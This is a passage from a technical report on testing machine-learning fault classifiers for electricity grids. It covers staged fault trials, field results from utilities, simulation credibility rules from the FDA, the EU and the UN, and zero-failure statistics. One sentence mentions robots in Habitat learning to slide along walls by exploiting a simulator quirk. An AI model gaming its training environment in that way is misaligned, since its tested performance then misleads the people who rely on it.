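| Independent fallback | Conventional relays, except for many high-impedance faults | A person who can stop the robot | A safety driver in testing, limited remote help later | A radiologist |

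### Reasons for optimism

Engineers can calculate how voltage and current behave on a line with known properties, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a pedestrian or a tumour in the same way. The grid classifier's input is also small. A French grid recording has six channels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels that may reveal which hospital it came from. A grid classifier could still learn a shortcut, such as relying on one substation's background noise, but engineers have fewer places to look for it.

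Many substations already have recorders, and developers can run any number of classifiers on the same recording. The biggest advantage, though, is that conventional relays can keep protecting the grid during a test. *Evaluation of Ultra-High-Speed Line Protection, Traveling-Wave Fault Locating* (Shanyata, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports that NamPower, Namibia's national utility, installed new ultra-high-speed relays to monitor a 220 kV line and evaluate the relays' performance. A utility could test a classifier in a similar way for years, whereas Waymo had to remove its human fallback to find out how its cars drive without one.

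Conventional relays also provide quick labels. If a classifier reports a short circuit and the relays at both ends of the line trip for one, the classifier was probably right, and engineers can find this out the same day. This doesn't work for faults that the relays miss.

### Rare faults and unreliable labels

Faults are rare on any one line, but a large utility has many. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in California, uses settings that disconnect lines faster when the fire risk is high. These settings led to 2,820 outages in 2024 on a network of about 44,000 miles, according to *ISM Status Update Report 6* (2025) by Filsinger Energy Partners, PG&E's independent safety monitor. Well-labelled events are scarce, since PG&E did not know the cause of 38% of these outages. That share fell to 32% in 2025, partly because staff began matching outages to lightning records.

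Labels are least reliable for high-impedance faults. *A Case Study* (Akers, Ooten and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from the utility PacifiCorp and the relay manufacturer SEL, explains that when a crew finds nothing after an alarm, the utility usually records the alarm as false or indeterminate, yet many of these faults leave almost nothing to see. On one PacifiCorp line, repeated patrols found no fault, and engineers wrongly suspected a voltage regulator. They eventually used smart-meter alarms and a small drop in load to find a loose wire that had overheated and welded itself to a fuse mount. A dataset built from the first patrol's findings would have labelled this real fault as a false alarm, and a classifier that detected it would have been marked wrong.

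Networks also differ in ways that a new threshold may not fix. *Protection Methods to Reduce Wildfire Risk from Transmission and Distribution Lines* (Hayes and Sykes, 2025) compares six utilities whose distribution lines run at 4 to 34 kV, have three or four wires, and are earthed in several ways. On many four-wire systems, current from unbalanced loads returns along the same path as fault current and can completely hide a small fault. PG&E had therefore installed its downed-conductor detection only on three-wire lines by early 2025.

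Inverters make this worse because they change what a fault looks like, so a recording from ten years ago may be a poor guide to faults on the same line today. Breast imaging has a milder version of this problem because only the X-ray equipment changes, not the anatomy.

For ordinary short circuits, the grid still seems better placed than driving or medicine, because relays provide a fallback and a label. For high-impedance faults, it may be the worst placed of the four. An undated paper from the relay manufacturer GE quotes a Texas A&M University researcher who said line crews had told him that as many as a third to a half of fallen wires were still live when the crews arrived. He added that there were no good statistics.

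### Staging faults on purpose

Engineers have staged high-impedance faults for decades because they can't wait for enough natural ones. One of the largest collections of data from staged faults is the Powerline Bushfire Safety Program's *Vegetation Conduction Ignition Test Report and Data* (2025), which the Australian state of Victoria published partly to help developers build better detectors. It contains about 50,000 files from 1,038 tests in which current flowed through vegetation. Tests on working lines are usually much smaller. *Performance of high-impedance fault detection algorithms in long-term field trials* (Russell and Benner, 1994) describes a trial of prototype detectors at five utilities, in which one unit was exposed to 62 staged faults.

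In one recent series of tests, Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues staged 22 faults in three days on two PG&E lines that were supplying customers (*New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, 2025). They connected one phase through a fuse, a bank of resistors and an automatic switch to either a wire above the ground or a tree branch. The resistors limited the current in most tests, and the fuse was meant to disconnect the experiment before customers lost power. Equipment at the substation recorded the faults mixed with ordinary load, as a real detector would receive them.

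Published costs are scarce. The Australian trade publication Timberbiz reports that Victoria's government allocated $5.5 million to test a device that limits fault current, but doesn't give a cost per fault. The engineering society IEEE PES (2025) called for an industry consortium to stage faults at a high-current test facility. The aim was to predict fires, not test detectors, but the call suggests that a large programme would be hard for one utility to run alone.

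Staged faults are also hard to repeat. *High-Impedance Fault Detection* (Hou, 2009) describes tests by SEL and several utilities, and concludes that "you cannot get the same fault twice". The tests included two series three years apart on the same line, at the same sites and in similar weather. At one site, a detector missed a 31-ampere fault on gravel in 2005 but caught a 25-ampere one in 2008. The crews kept changing the depth and wetness of the gravel, so this was not an exact repeat, but two faults through tree branches gave the same pattern. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated one test with the wire in the same position. The current reached 7.5 amperes both times, but the first fault lasted 22 seconds before the switch opened and the second lasted three.

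A detector's measured success rate also depends on the surfaces used in the tests. A live wire on asphalt or dry sand produced no measurable current in Hou's tests, so no detector at the substation could find it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faults on soil and none on asphalt. It would score 80% if engineers staged every test on soil, but it would catch only 40% of faults in a city where half of all fallen wires land on asphalt and half on soil. Hou therefore objects to the single detection rates that manufacturers advertised, some close to 100%, and recommends a separate figure for each surface.

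Staging can also leave out the start of the event. Hou's crews lowered a live wire onto the surface with a rod or ropes. When a wire breaks in service, the line often loses some load, or the wire touches another conductor as it falls and causes a brief surge of current. Some detectors use these signs to distinguish a fallen wire from other arcing, so a test without them could underrate those detectors.

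Simulation is not yet a good substitute. Hou questioned whether existing models of these faults were valid. Sixteen years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues cited his work when they wrote that the moving wire, the changing material and the unstable arc are hard to capture even in advanced simulations.

### Laboratory methods in the field

Most high-impedance fault detectors work by detecting arcing. An arc distorts the current and adds harmonics (components at multiples of the grid's frequency) that tend to vary randomly. Many developers learned this from faults staged in laboratories, without customer load or a realistic path through the earth.

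The PG&E tests showed why this can fail. Some fallen wires lay still and arced steadily, without the variation that certain detectors need. When a wire touched a branch, the fault began as a simple resistance with no visible arcing, and the current often stayed below one ampere for many minutes. One long redwood branch seemed to be entirely on fire while the current was still under an ampere. A detector that relies on strong or irregular arcing might respond only after the fire has started.

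Fitzgerald and colleagues then designed a rule for the early stage, based on a slow rise in the power flowing from one phase to earth. It detected all ten branch faults from the second and third days. This is promising, but they designed the rule using these same tests and do not report a count of false alarms during normal operation.

Pepco, which supplies the Washington DC area, has much longer experience. In the early 2000s it installed detectors that only raised alarms, then let them trip lines once the alarms had matched crews' reports of fallen wires. *Recent Utility Experience with High Impedance Fault Detection* (Chai, Parsick and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about 780 of these relays over 17 months and found 42 trips. Crews found a wire on the ground in 29 cases, another real fault in six and nothing in seven. The paper gives "detection rates" of 70% and 83%, but these figures measure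 precision. Recall is unknown because nobody counted the fallen wires that the relays missed.

Seven unexplained trips in 1,105 relay-years is about one per relay every 158 years, which is impressive security for such a difficult task. Even so, the relays met disturbances in service that their designers had apparently not allowed for. In one case, the likely cause was a faulty electronic device whose current kept dropping and recovering, which the relay misidentified as a broken wire. Chai and colleagues used the false trips to propose changes to the algorithm.

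PPL, another American utility, appears to have had more success with its detectors, though usually with help from its operators. *Practical Experience With High-Impedance Fault Detection in Distribution Systems—Continued* (Kistler, Heleniak and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company isolated 31 of 33 known high-impedance faults, and that the detectors also operated eight times when no such fault was found. Only ten of the 31 isolations were automatic. In the rest, operators combined the alarm with other evidence, such as a loss of voltage or calls from customers, so the 94% success rate describes the detectors and operators together. It also excludes faults that nobody discovered. PPL found one encroaching tree only when its contact with the line had become severe enough to register as overcurrent. An investigation then showed that the detector had recorded arcing at least two years earlier.

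PG&E expanded its use of downed-conductor detectors quickly, and they caused 360 outages in 2024. PG&E recorded itself as the cause of 44% of these, and it told the monitor that most of that group were nuisance trips from software problems that emerged as it installed the detectors more widely. With fewer than 2,000 devices in service, that is roughly one nuisance trip for every ten devices in a year, far more than at Pepco. The two systems use different methods on different kinds of line, so this doesn't show which algorithm is better.

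PG&E judged that 55 of the 360 trips had probably prevented a fire. After software updates and a year of milder weather, the 2025 figure was 45 of 217, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The other trips were not all mistakes, since a detector can correctly disconnect a fault that would never have started a fire.

### What the grid can borrow

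Utilities can use shadow mode just as hospitals do. PacifiCorp already does something similar. It runs high-impedance detection on each line for monitoring only, investigates whatever sets it off, and allows tripping only after dealing with the causes. Utilities can also test classifiers at substations that supplied no training data, as is done with hospitals. They can also measure the component that the simulator represents badly, a method that worked for the ANYmal robot. Current transformers are an obvious candidate, because they can distort a relay's input and *PROTECT-90* leaves them out.

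Other methods need changes. Domain randomisation for the grid should vary switching, customer loads and faulty equipment at least as widely as the faults themselves, because a classifier can't undo a false trip. Predictivity studies can use the same correlation as in robotics, but they should combine recordings from several utilities, since one substation has too few faults. A utility could adapt Waymo's gradual expansion by adding one line and one task at a time. PPL, for example, allows automatic tripping only in the 15 minutes after ordinary protection has tripped and the line has been switched back on. A utility would also need to limit how many identical devices could make the same mistake in one storm.

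Randomised trials could work for classifiers that advise people. A utility could randomly choose the outages for which crews and operators see the classifier's advice, then compare how long crews take to find the fault and how often operators re-energise a faulted line. With thousands of outages a year, a large utility could measure a moderate difference in search time fairly quickly. Dangerous operator errors are presumably much rarer, so an effect on them would take far longer to detect.

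Grid engineers can't run hundreds of real trials from the same starting point, as the roboticists did, because even a carefully staged high-impedance fault develops differently each time. A person also has no time to review a trip for an ordinary short circuit the way radiologists review the AI's findings in breast screening. High-impedance faults can last for minutes or hours, which gave PPL's operators time to look for a second sign before they disconnected a line. Waiting for confirmation is risky, however, because a fallen live wire can kill someone in the meantime.

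## Rules on when simulation counts as evidence

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles already have written rules for judging simulated evidence. The manufacturer has to state exactly what it is using the simulation for, then provide evidence in proportion to the harm a wrong answer could do. None of the rules sets a minimum score for a simulation.

### Judging a model by its use

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. The FDA built on it in its own recommendations, the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). These cover models based on physics or other known mechanisms. The FDA's 2024 webinar of the same name explains the first three steps, using a metal implant that might crack as an example:

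1. The manufacturer states the question of interest, which is a specific question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is precise enough.
2. It states the context of use, meaning what the model will predict and how the manufacturer will combine the predictions with other evidence, such as laboratory or clinical tests.
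3. It assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.

Model risk has two parts. Model influence is the weight that the simulation carries compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that a wrong decision could do, allowing for both its severity and its probability. Engineers sometimes call model risk the product of the two, but neither has a unit, so the FDA recommends combining them in a grid. With three levels of each, a grid might look like this:

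| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low influence | Low risk | Low to medium | Medium |
| Medium influence | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| High influence | Medium | Medium to high | High risk |

A better model does not reduce the consequence, which depends only on the question. The influence depends on how people use the model, and is lower when a doctor sees a simulated result alongside other information than when the result alone determines the treatment.

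The risk then guides how much evidence the manufacturer should collect. In a laboratory comparison, for example, the manufacturer might test one sample, several samples or enough for a statistical analysis, and a medium risk could justify testing several. The FDA recommends that manufacturers present their plan for collecting evidence before they carry it out, so that its reviewers can object early. According to slides on V&V 40 hosted by the IMAG wiki, a US government site for modelling researchers, a manufacturer that can't produce the planned evidence may have to redefine the context of use. A narrower use carries less risk and so requires less evidence.

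### Verification, validation and applicability

Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Engineers look for bugs and estimate the numerical error from calculating in finite steps. They don't need real measurements for this. With a grid simulator, they could halve the time step and check that the waveform barely changes.

Validation compares a model's predictions with real measurements that the developers did not use to build it. The FDA treats calibration, in which developers adjust a model until it fits some data, as a separate kind of evidence that often only complements validation. The mammography score in VICTRE, the simulated breast-imaging trial, resulted partly from calibration.

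Applicability is how relevant the validation is to the intended use. A simulator might reproduce short circuits on a 90 kV overhead line almost perfectly, but this would be weak evidence that it can reproduce a branch smouldering on a 12 kV line. The more the intended use differs from the validation tests, the more the manufacturer has to rely on argument instead of measurement.

ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to a simulation of the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. The simulation identifies which tray size would do worst in a physical fatigue test. An example with invented numbers shows why the same simulation might be acceptable for that use but not for another. Suppose the metal can withstand a repeated stress of 500 megapascals (MPa), and the simulator underestimates every stress by a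 fifth.

| Tray size | Simulated peak stress (MPa) | Real peak stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 340 | 425 |
| Medium | 380 | 475 |
| Large | 420 | 525 |

If the manufacturer uses the simulation only to choose which size to test, it correctly picks the large tray. The tray cracks in the laboratory, and the manufacturer redesigns it. If the manufacturer instead uses the simulation to replace the physical test, it sees a peak stress of 420 MPa, well under the limit, and sells a tray that can crack inside a patient.

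The decision consequence is the same in both cases, but the simulation's influence is much higher when it replaces the test than when it only selects the size to test. Choosing a size still requires some validation, because a simulator that ranked the sizes wrongly could lead the manufacturer to test the small tray instead of the large one. Measuring the strain on a few trays of each size might be enough to check the ranking. To replace the test, the manufacturer would need to show that the simulated stresses themselves are accurate and leave a margin for the remaining error.

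During the webinar, someone asked whether a device in the highest-risk class could be approved with simulation as its only evidence. An FDA reviewer answered that this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice, because the model's influence would be at its maximum.

### When the simulator trains another model

The FDA's guidance excludes stand-alone machine learning. A fault classifier trained in simulation involves both a physics simulator that produces the waveforms and a neural network that learns from them. For medical devices that combine physics-based and machine learning models, the FDA advises manufacturers to separate the two as far as possible and apply the guidance only to the physics part.

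Checking the simulator and the classifier separately is useful but can miss errors that arise when the two are combined. The robots that learned to slide along walls in Habitat exploited a feature of the simulator that had seemed harmless. A fault classifier could similarly learn to depend on clean current signals that no real instrument transformer provides. Validating the simulator therefore can't replace testing the finished classifier on real recordings.

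The FDA has started to apply the same ideas to AI. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, its draft for makers of drugs and biological products, sets out seven steps that end with a decision on whether the AI model is adequate for its context of use. The draft again combines influence and consequence in a risk matrix, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*. This suggests that the framework can also apply to models that aren't based on physics, although the draft doesn't cover medical devices or relays.

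### What the EU requires of a virtual test track

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road, but they must show that the simulated results agree with physical tests.

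The regulation treats the linked programs that simulate the road, sensors and vehicle as one "toolchain". The manufacturer documents this toolchain in a simulation handbook, which has to cover:

- the purpose of the simulated tests, and the toolchain's assumptions and known limits
- the data and scenarios that the manufacturer used for validation
- the inputs that affect the results most
- the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and its combined effect on the results
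- the software version behind each result

If the results are very uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. The assessment ends by defining the conditions in which the toolchain can support approval. For example, a toolchain might qualify for dry motorways but not for snow.

The regulation does not specify how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and justifies it for each test objective. It must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. This is hard to ensure, since no finite set of scenarios can rule out an omission like the false frequency reading at Blue Cut.

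Physical tests provide a partial safeguard. The approval authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests of the toolchain. It can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone and must conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, where they are relevant to the vehicle's intended conditions. On a track, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h. On the road, it must handle junctions, roundabouts and roadworks. These tests could expose a badly wrong simulation, but they are far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

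After approval, the manufacturer must report without delay any critical event, such as a collision in which someone needs medical help. Every year it must show that the vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. This comparison gives the authority a chance to find out if the simulation was too optimistic.

The EU's small-series scheme also lets manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, which limits how many cars could share an undiscovered error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It adds tests for parking systems but leaves the toolchain rules unchanged.

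### The UN regulation in late 2026

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two legal texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that members of a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for one text, and that 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the other under a 1998 agreement. Only the 1958 agreement lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks.

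Under both texts, manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. Virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

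As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185, the text under the 1958 agreement, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July and will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It should enter into force at the end of January 2027. The forum established the other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, in June, but countries have to apply it through their own laws.

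Much of the detail is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a guidance document dated 13 November on the evidence manufacturers should provide, as well as plans for further work on credibility and testing. A related workshop in May looked at virtual testing for vehicle rules in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), the workshop's participants still needed to agree on points that largely determine how strict an assessment is in practice, including safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills.

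### Electricity under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people's health and safety or property if it fails. A classifier that trips breakers would almost certainly qualify, while one that sorts recordings after the event probably would not. A classifier that advises a control-room operator is harder to place, because its status depends on what the operator might do with a wrong answer.

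Three of the Act's articles matter most for testing, and none of them sets a numerical threshold. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

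The Act has no rule on when simulated data are good enough to train or test a high-risk system, and it makes testing in real-world conditions optional. It mentions synthetic data in other contexts, for example as an alternative to sensitive personal data when a developer checks for bias. A provider could therefore presumably rely on simulated faults if it can argue that they are representative. That would be hard to argue for a tripping classifier tested only on *PROTECT-90*, which contains no switching events. But the provider makes this judgement first, because the Act lets it assess this kind of system without an outside body.

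These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for electricity. The delay gives European standards bodies more time to write the technical standards meant to make the Act's general terms more specific.

### No threshold for the grid

Grid organisations have nothing comparable for learned fault classifiers. NERC's MOD-033 covers planners' models of the grid, not classifiers trained on simulated waveforms.

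Existing official guidance is general. In 2025, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. That December, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued principles for using AI in industrial control systems, which call for human oversight and a safe way to fail. Neither document sets a minimum number of real faults or a maximum gap between simulated and field performance. Public guidance from NERC, the IEEE's protection committee, the international engineering association CIGRE and energy ministries appears to contain no such threshold either. A utility that wanted to let a classifier trip breakers would have to decide for itself how much field evidence was enough.

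### Do credibility assessments become paperwork?

Critics object that a manufacturer can follow all these procedures and still have an inaccurate model. ESRD, a simulation-software company, argues in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that credibility standards check whether engineers carried out the right activities, but a decision-maker needs to know the size of the error in the quantity that matters. A model could comply fully even if nobody had calculated that error.

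An FDA staff member conceded in the webinar that justifying the amount of evidence is "somewhat subjective sometimes", and that V&V 40 has no method for calculating a final credibility value. This was partly deliberate. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, reports that the committee behind V&V 40 wanted each organisation to be responsible for determining its own risk. NASA's standard is stricter and prescribes a level of evidence for every activity at each level of risk.

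This discretion is a problem because the manufacturer wants approval and also drafts the risk rating, proposes the tolerance and selects the tests. An expert reviewer can challenge only what the documents show, which is why audits missed the problems at the Texas solar plants.

A universal error threshold would often be wrong. In the tibial tray example, a 20% error is harmless when the manufacturer is choosing which size to test, but dangerous when the simulation replaces the test. A universal 5% limit would forbid the harmless use, while a 20% limit would permit the dangerous one. If the manufacturer has to write down its judgement, a reviewer can at least challenge a particular assumption before the tests begin.

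*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes weighing the expected harm from a model's wrong outputs against the model's benefits and the risk of continuing existing practice. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a common test in British safety law. The paper applies the idea to a model that classifies X-ray images of welds, and includes the value of information, which is how much collecting more data first would be expected to improve a decision.

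This comparison would probably favour different standards of evidence for different grid faults. Ordinary relays miss many fallen wires, so an imperfect detector could reduce the danger even if the evidence for it was incomplete. But relays already clear most short circuits quickly, so a learned replacement would need much stronger evidence to justify the risk of new errors.

This reply is convincing only if the estimate of the model's risk is sound, and a manufacturer that has misjudged its simulator will also misjudge the risk. The EU's driving rules handle this better than an assessment based only on documents, because the authority must witness physical tests and the manufacturer must report what happens on the road. The AI Act, as it applies to electricity, has no equivalent of the witnessed tests.

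## How many real events a safety claim needs

The rules for medical devices, vehicles and AI leave applicants to justify how much evidence is enough. The answer depends on the harm a mistake would do, so statistics can't settle it. But statistics can be used to calculate the minimum number of real events needed to support any error rate a developer wants to claim. For a classifier that trips breakers, that minimum is far higher than the number of faults in most published field tests.

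### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of faults wrong, and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it gets n faults in a row right is (1 − p)^n. If it does get n real faults right, the developer can rule out any error rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. Treating a chance of 5% or less as unlikely gives 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

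The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To claim an error rate below one in 100, a developer needs about 300 faults without an error. A claim of less than one in 1,000 requires about 3,000, which would take 300 years to collect at a substation that has 10 faults a year.

A single error raises the requirement from 3,000 faults to about 4,700, and two errors raise it to 6,300. The developer should also set the length of the test in advance, because extending it until the classifier passes raises the chance of passing a bad classifier above 5%.

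Good classifiers often fail this test too. A classifier with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would classify 3,000 faults without an error only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier would need an error rate of about one in 28,000.

The best-known use of the rule is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock at RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was lower. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, since an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths.

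Waymo had to put its cars into service to reach about 270 million driverless miles, whereas a utility can collect its evidence in shadow mode. The utility can also run each new version on the old recordings, so an update doesn't reset the count to zero. But recordings that the developers used to correct the previous version no longer count as independent evidence.

### Pooling 300 substations

300 substations with 10 faults a year each would supply the 3,000 faults in one year. But the calculation still requires the errors to be independent, and faults often come in groups. Suppose the 3,000 faults happen in 600 storms, five in each, and the classifier gets either all of a storm's faults right or all of them wrong. The utility then has only 600 independent events, and zero errors would show an error rate below 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

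Pooling also gives an average over all the substations, which applies to any one of them only if the utility assumes they are alike. Ten faults without an error at one substation show only that the error rate there is below 26%. If the classifier is perfect at 299 substations but gets 20% of faults wrong at the last one, which has an unusual type of earthing, there is an 11% chance that it makes no errors that year. The utility would then correctly conclude that the average error rate was below 0.1%, even though the rate at one substation was 200 times that limit.

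A partial remedy is to group the substations by properties that change what a fault looks like, such as earthing, voltage and nearby inverters, and to require enough faults in each group. A claim of one in 1,000 for each of ten groups would take 30,000 faults.

### Two errors in 145 faults

The best field result for a classifier trained partly on simulated faults comes from the Western Interconnection, where Otudi and colleagues' classifier probably made two errors in 145 faults. That is an error rate of 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17% (one in 600) to 4.9% (one in 20).

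The result does support the claim that simulated training data helped. The same algorithm made about 13 errors on the same 145 faults when trained without simulated data. Even if the two versions had no errors in common, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The 2017 test can't support a claim about each fault type. The recordings from both years include only 14 three-phase faults. If seven of these were in the test year and the classifier got them all right, its error rate on three-phase faults could still be as high as 35%. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which faults occurred in 2017, not for the doubtful labels.

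### When harmless events outnumber faults

All 145 events were faults, so they provide no evidence about false trips. Harmless disturbances such as switching are much more common than faults, so false trips can be a serious problem even at a low error rate.

Suppose a site has 20 faults and 2,000 harmless disturbances a year. A detector catches 99% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the disturbances. It raises 19.8 true alarms and 20 false ones a year, so about half of its alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of faults and disturbances, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

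The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates. The last two columns apply the zero-failure rule to the harmless disturbances.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real faults | Disturbances needed without a false alarm | Years at this site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 50% | 300 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 91% | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 95% | 6,000 | 3 |
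| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99% | 30,000 | 15 |

Harmless disturbances are so common that a low false-alarm rate is fairly quick to demonstrate. Three years at this site could show a rate below 0.05%, while showing that the detector misses fewer than 1% of faults would take 300 faults, or 15 years. Security (avoiding false alarms) has to meet a stricter limit than dependability (detecting faults), but the evidence for it accumulates much faster, provided that someone records the harmless disturbances as well as the faults.

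Developers also need to define what counts as an event. The detectors trained on *PROTECT-90* make 400 decisions a second, or about 12.6 billion a year. If their allowed rate of one false trip per 1,000 windows applied all year, each detector would give more than 12 million false signals. The real number would probably be far lower, because the measured rates come from the moments around a fault. Still, a rate per window is hard to interpret until someone converts it into false trips per year.

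### The record of existing relays

A new method also has to be compared with the relays that utilities already have. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) gives the definition of NERC's misoperation rate:

misoperation rate = misoperations ÷ total protection system operations

The rate fell from 6.3% in 2023 to 5.6% in 2024, according to the counts in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). Regional figures are similar. WECC reports 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives nearly 6% for 2024 in the region that MRO oversees in the middle of the continent, and projects about the same for 2025.

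The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations, which isn't the probability that a relay gets an event wrong. Misoperations include trips when there was no fault, but the denominator leaves out all the harmless disturbances that relays correctly ignored. The rate can also change with the weather. In the Northeast it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024, as misoperations increased from 145 to 191 and operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC thinks operations probably fell because of factors such as better conditions and vegetation management. If they had stayed at the 2023 level, the 2024 rate would have been 10.9%.

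The results don't show that the Western Interconnection classifier beats the existing relays, even though the top of its confidence interval, 4.9%, is below their 5.6%. The classifier only had to name the type of fault in events that another model had already picked out, so it could not trip unnecessarily, which is the most common error among existing relays.

For a fairer comparison, we can calculate the misoperation rate of the detector in the base-rate example. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would have 20 false trips and 0.2 missed faults a year, against about 40 trips in total, so its misoperation rate would be 51%. Getting close to 5.6% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. The exact figure depends on the invented ratio of 100 disturbances to each fault, but with any realistic ratio the false-alarm rate would probably have to be well below 1%.

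Missed trips need a separate target. On the western grid, six of the 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025 were missed or slow trips, or about 0.5%. A classifier would have to handle about 600 faults without a missed or slow trip to show that its rate is lower. The target is uncertain, since six events in one quarter are compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.2% to 1.1%.

### Combining simulated and real events

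Simulation can reduce the number of real events a developer needs, even if its scores are wrong. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Scientists have used it to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, for instance when classifying galaxies. For a simulator, the estimate is:

estimated real score = mean simulated score + mean of (real score − simulated score) on paired events

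A paired event is one the developer has tested both in reality and in simulation. In an invented example, a classifier gets 2% of 20,000 simulated faults wrong. The utility replays 400 recorded faults in the simulator, and the classifier gets 5% of the real recordings wrong and 3% of their simulated copies. The estimated real error rate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%. This estimate is lower than the 5% measured on the recordings because those 400 faults were harder than average even in simulation, which suggests that the utility happened to record a difficult sample.

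The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. But the simulated cases must have the same mix of conditions as real faults, or the estimate will be wrong. *PROTECT-90* would not qualify, since its four fault types are about equally common.

How much the method helps depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated scores across paired events. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the gain for a version that multiplies the simulated scores by the best coefficient. When simulated cases are plentiful, each real event is worth this many ordinary ones:

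gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5 the gain is 1.33, so 750 real events combined with simulation give the same precision as 1,000 real events alone. With ρ = 0.9 the gain is 5.3, and only 190 real events are needed. The coefficient matters when the correlation is modest. Without it, a ρ of 0.5 gives no gain if real and simulated scores have the same variance.

A high ρ is hard to achieve for a classifier's errors. Suppose it misclassifies 50 of 1,000 real faults and 50 of their simulated copies. If 26 of the errors are on the same faults, ρ is about 0.5. A ρ of 0.9 would take 45 shared errors, so the simulator would have to reproduce almost every condition that causes errors in the field.

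### What robot tests have saved

Roboticists have tried the method on real machines. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. They built a digital copy of each item from a photograph and repeated the tests in simulation. Luo and colleagues applied their version to a self-driving car and a four-legged robot.

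| Test | Paired real tests | ρ | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, same policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car, distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in walking speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

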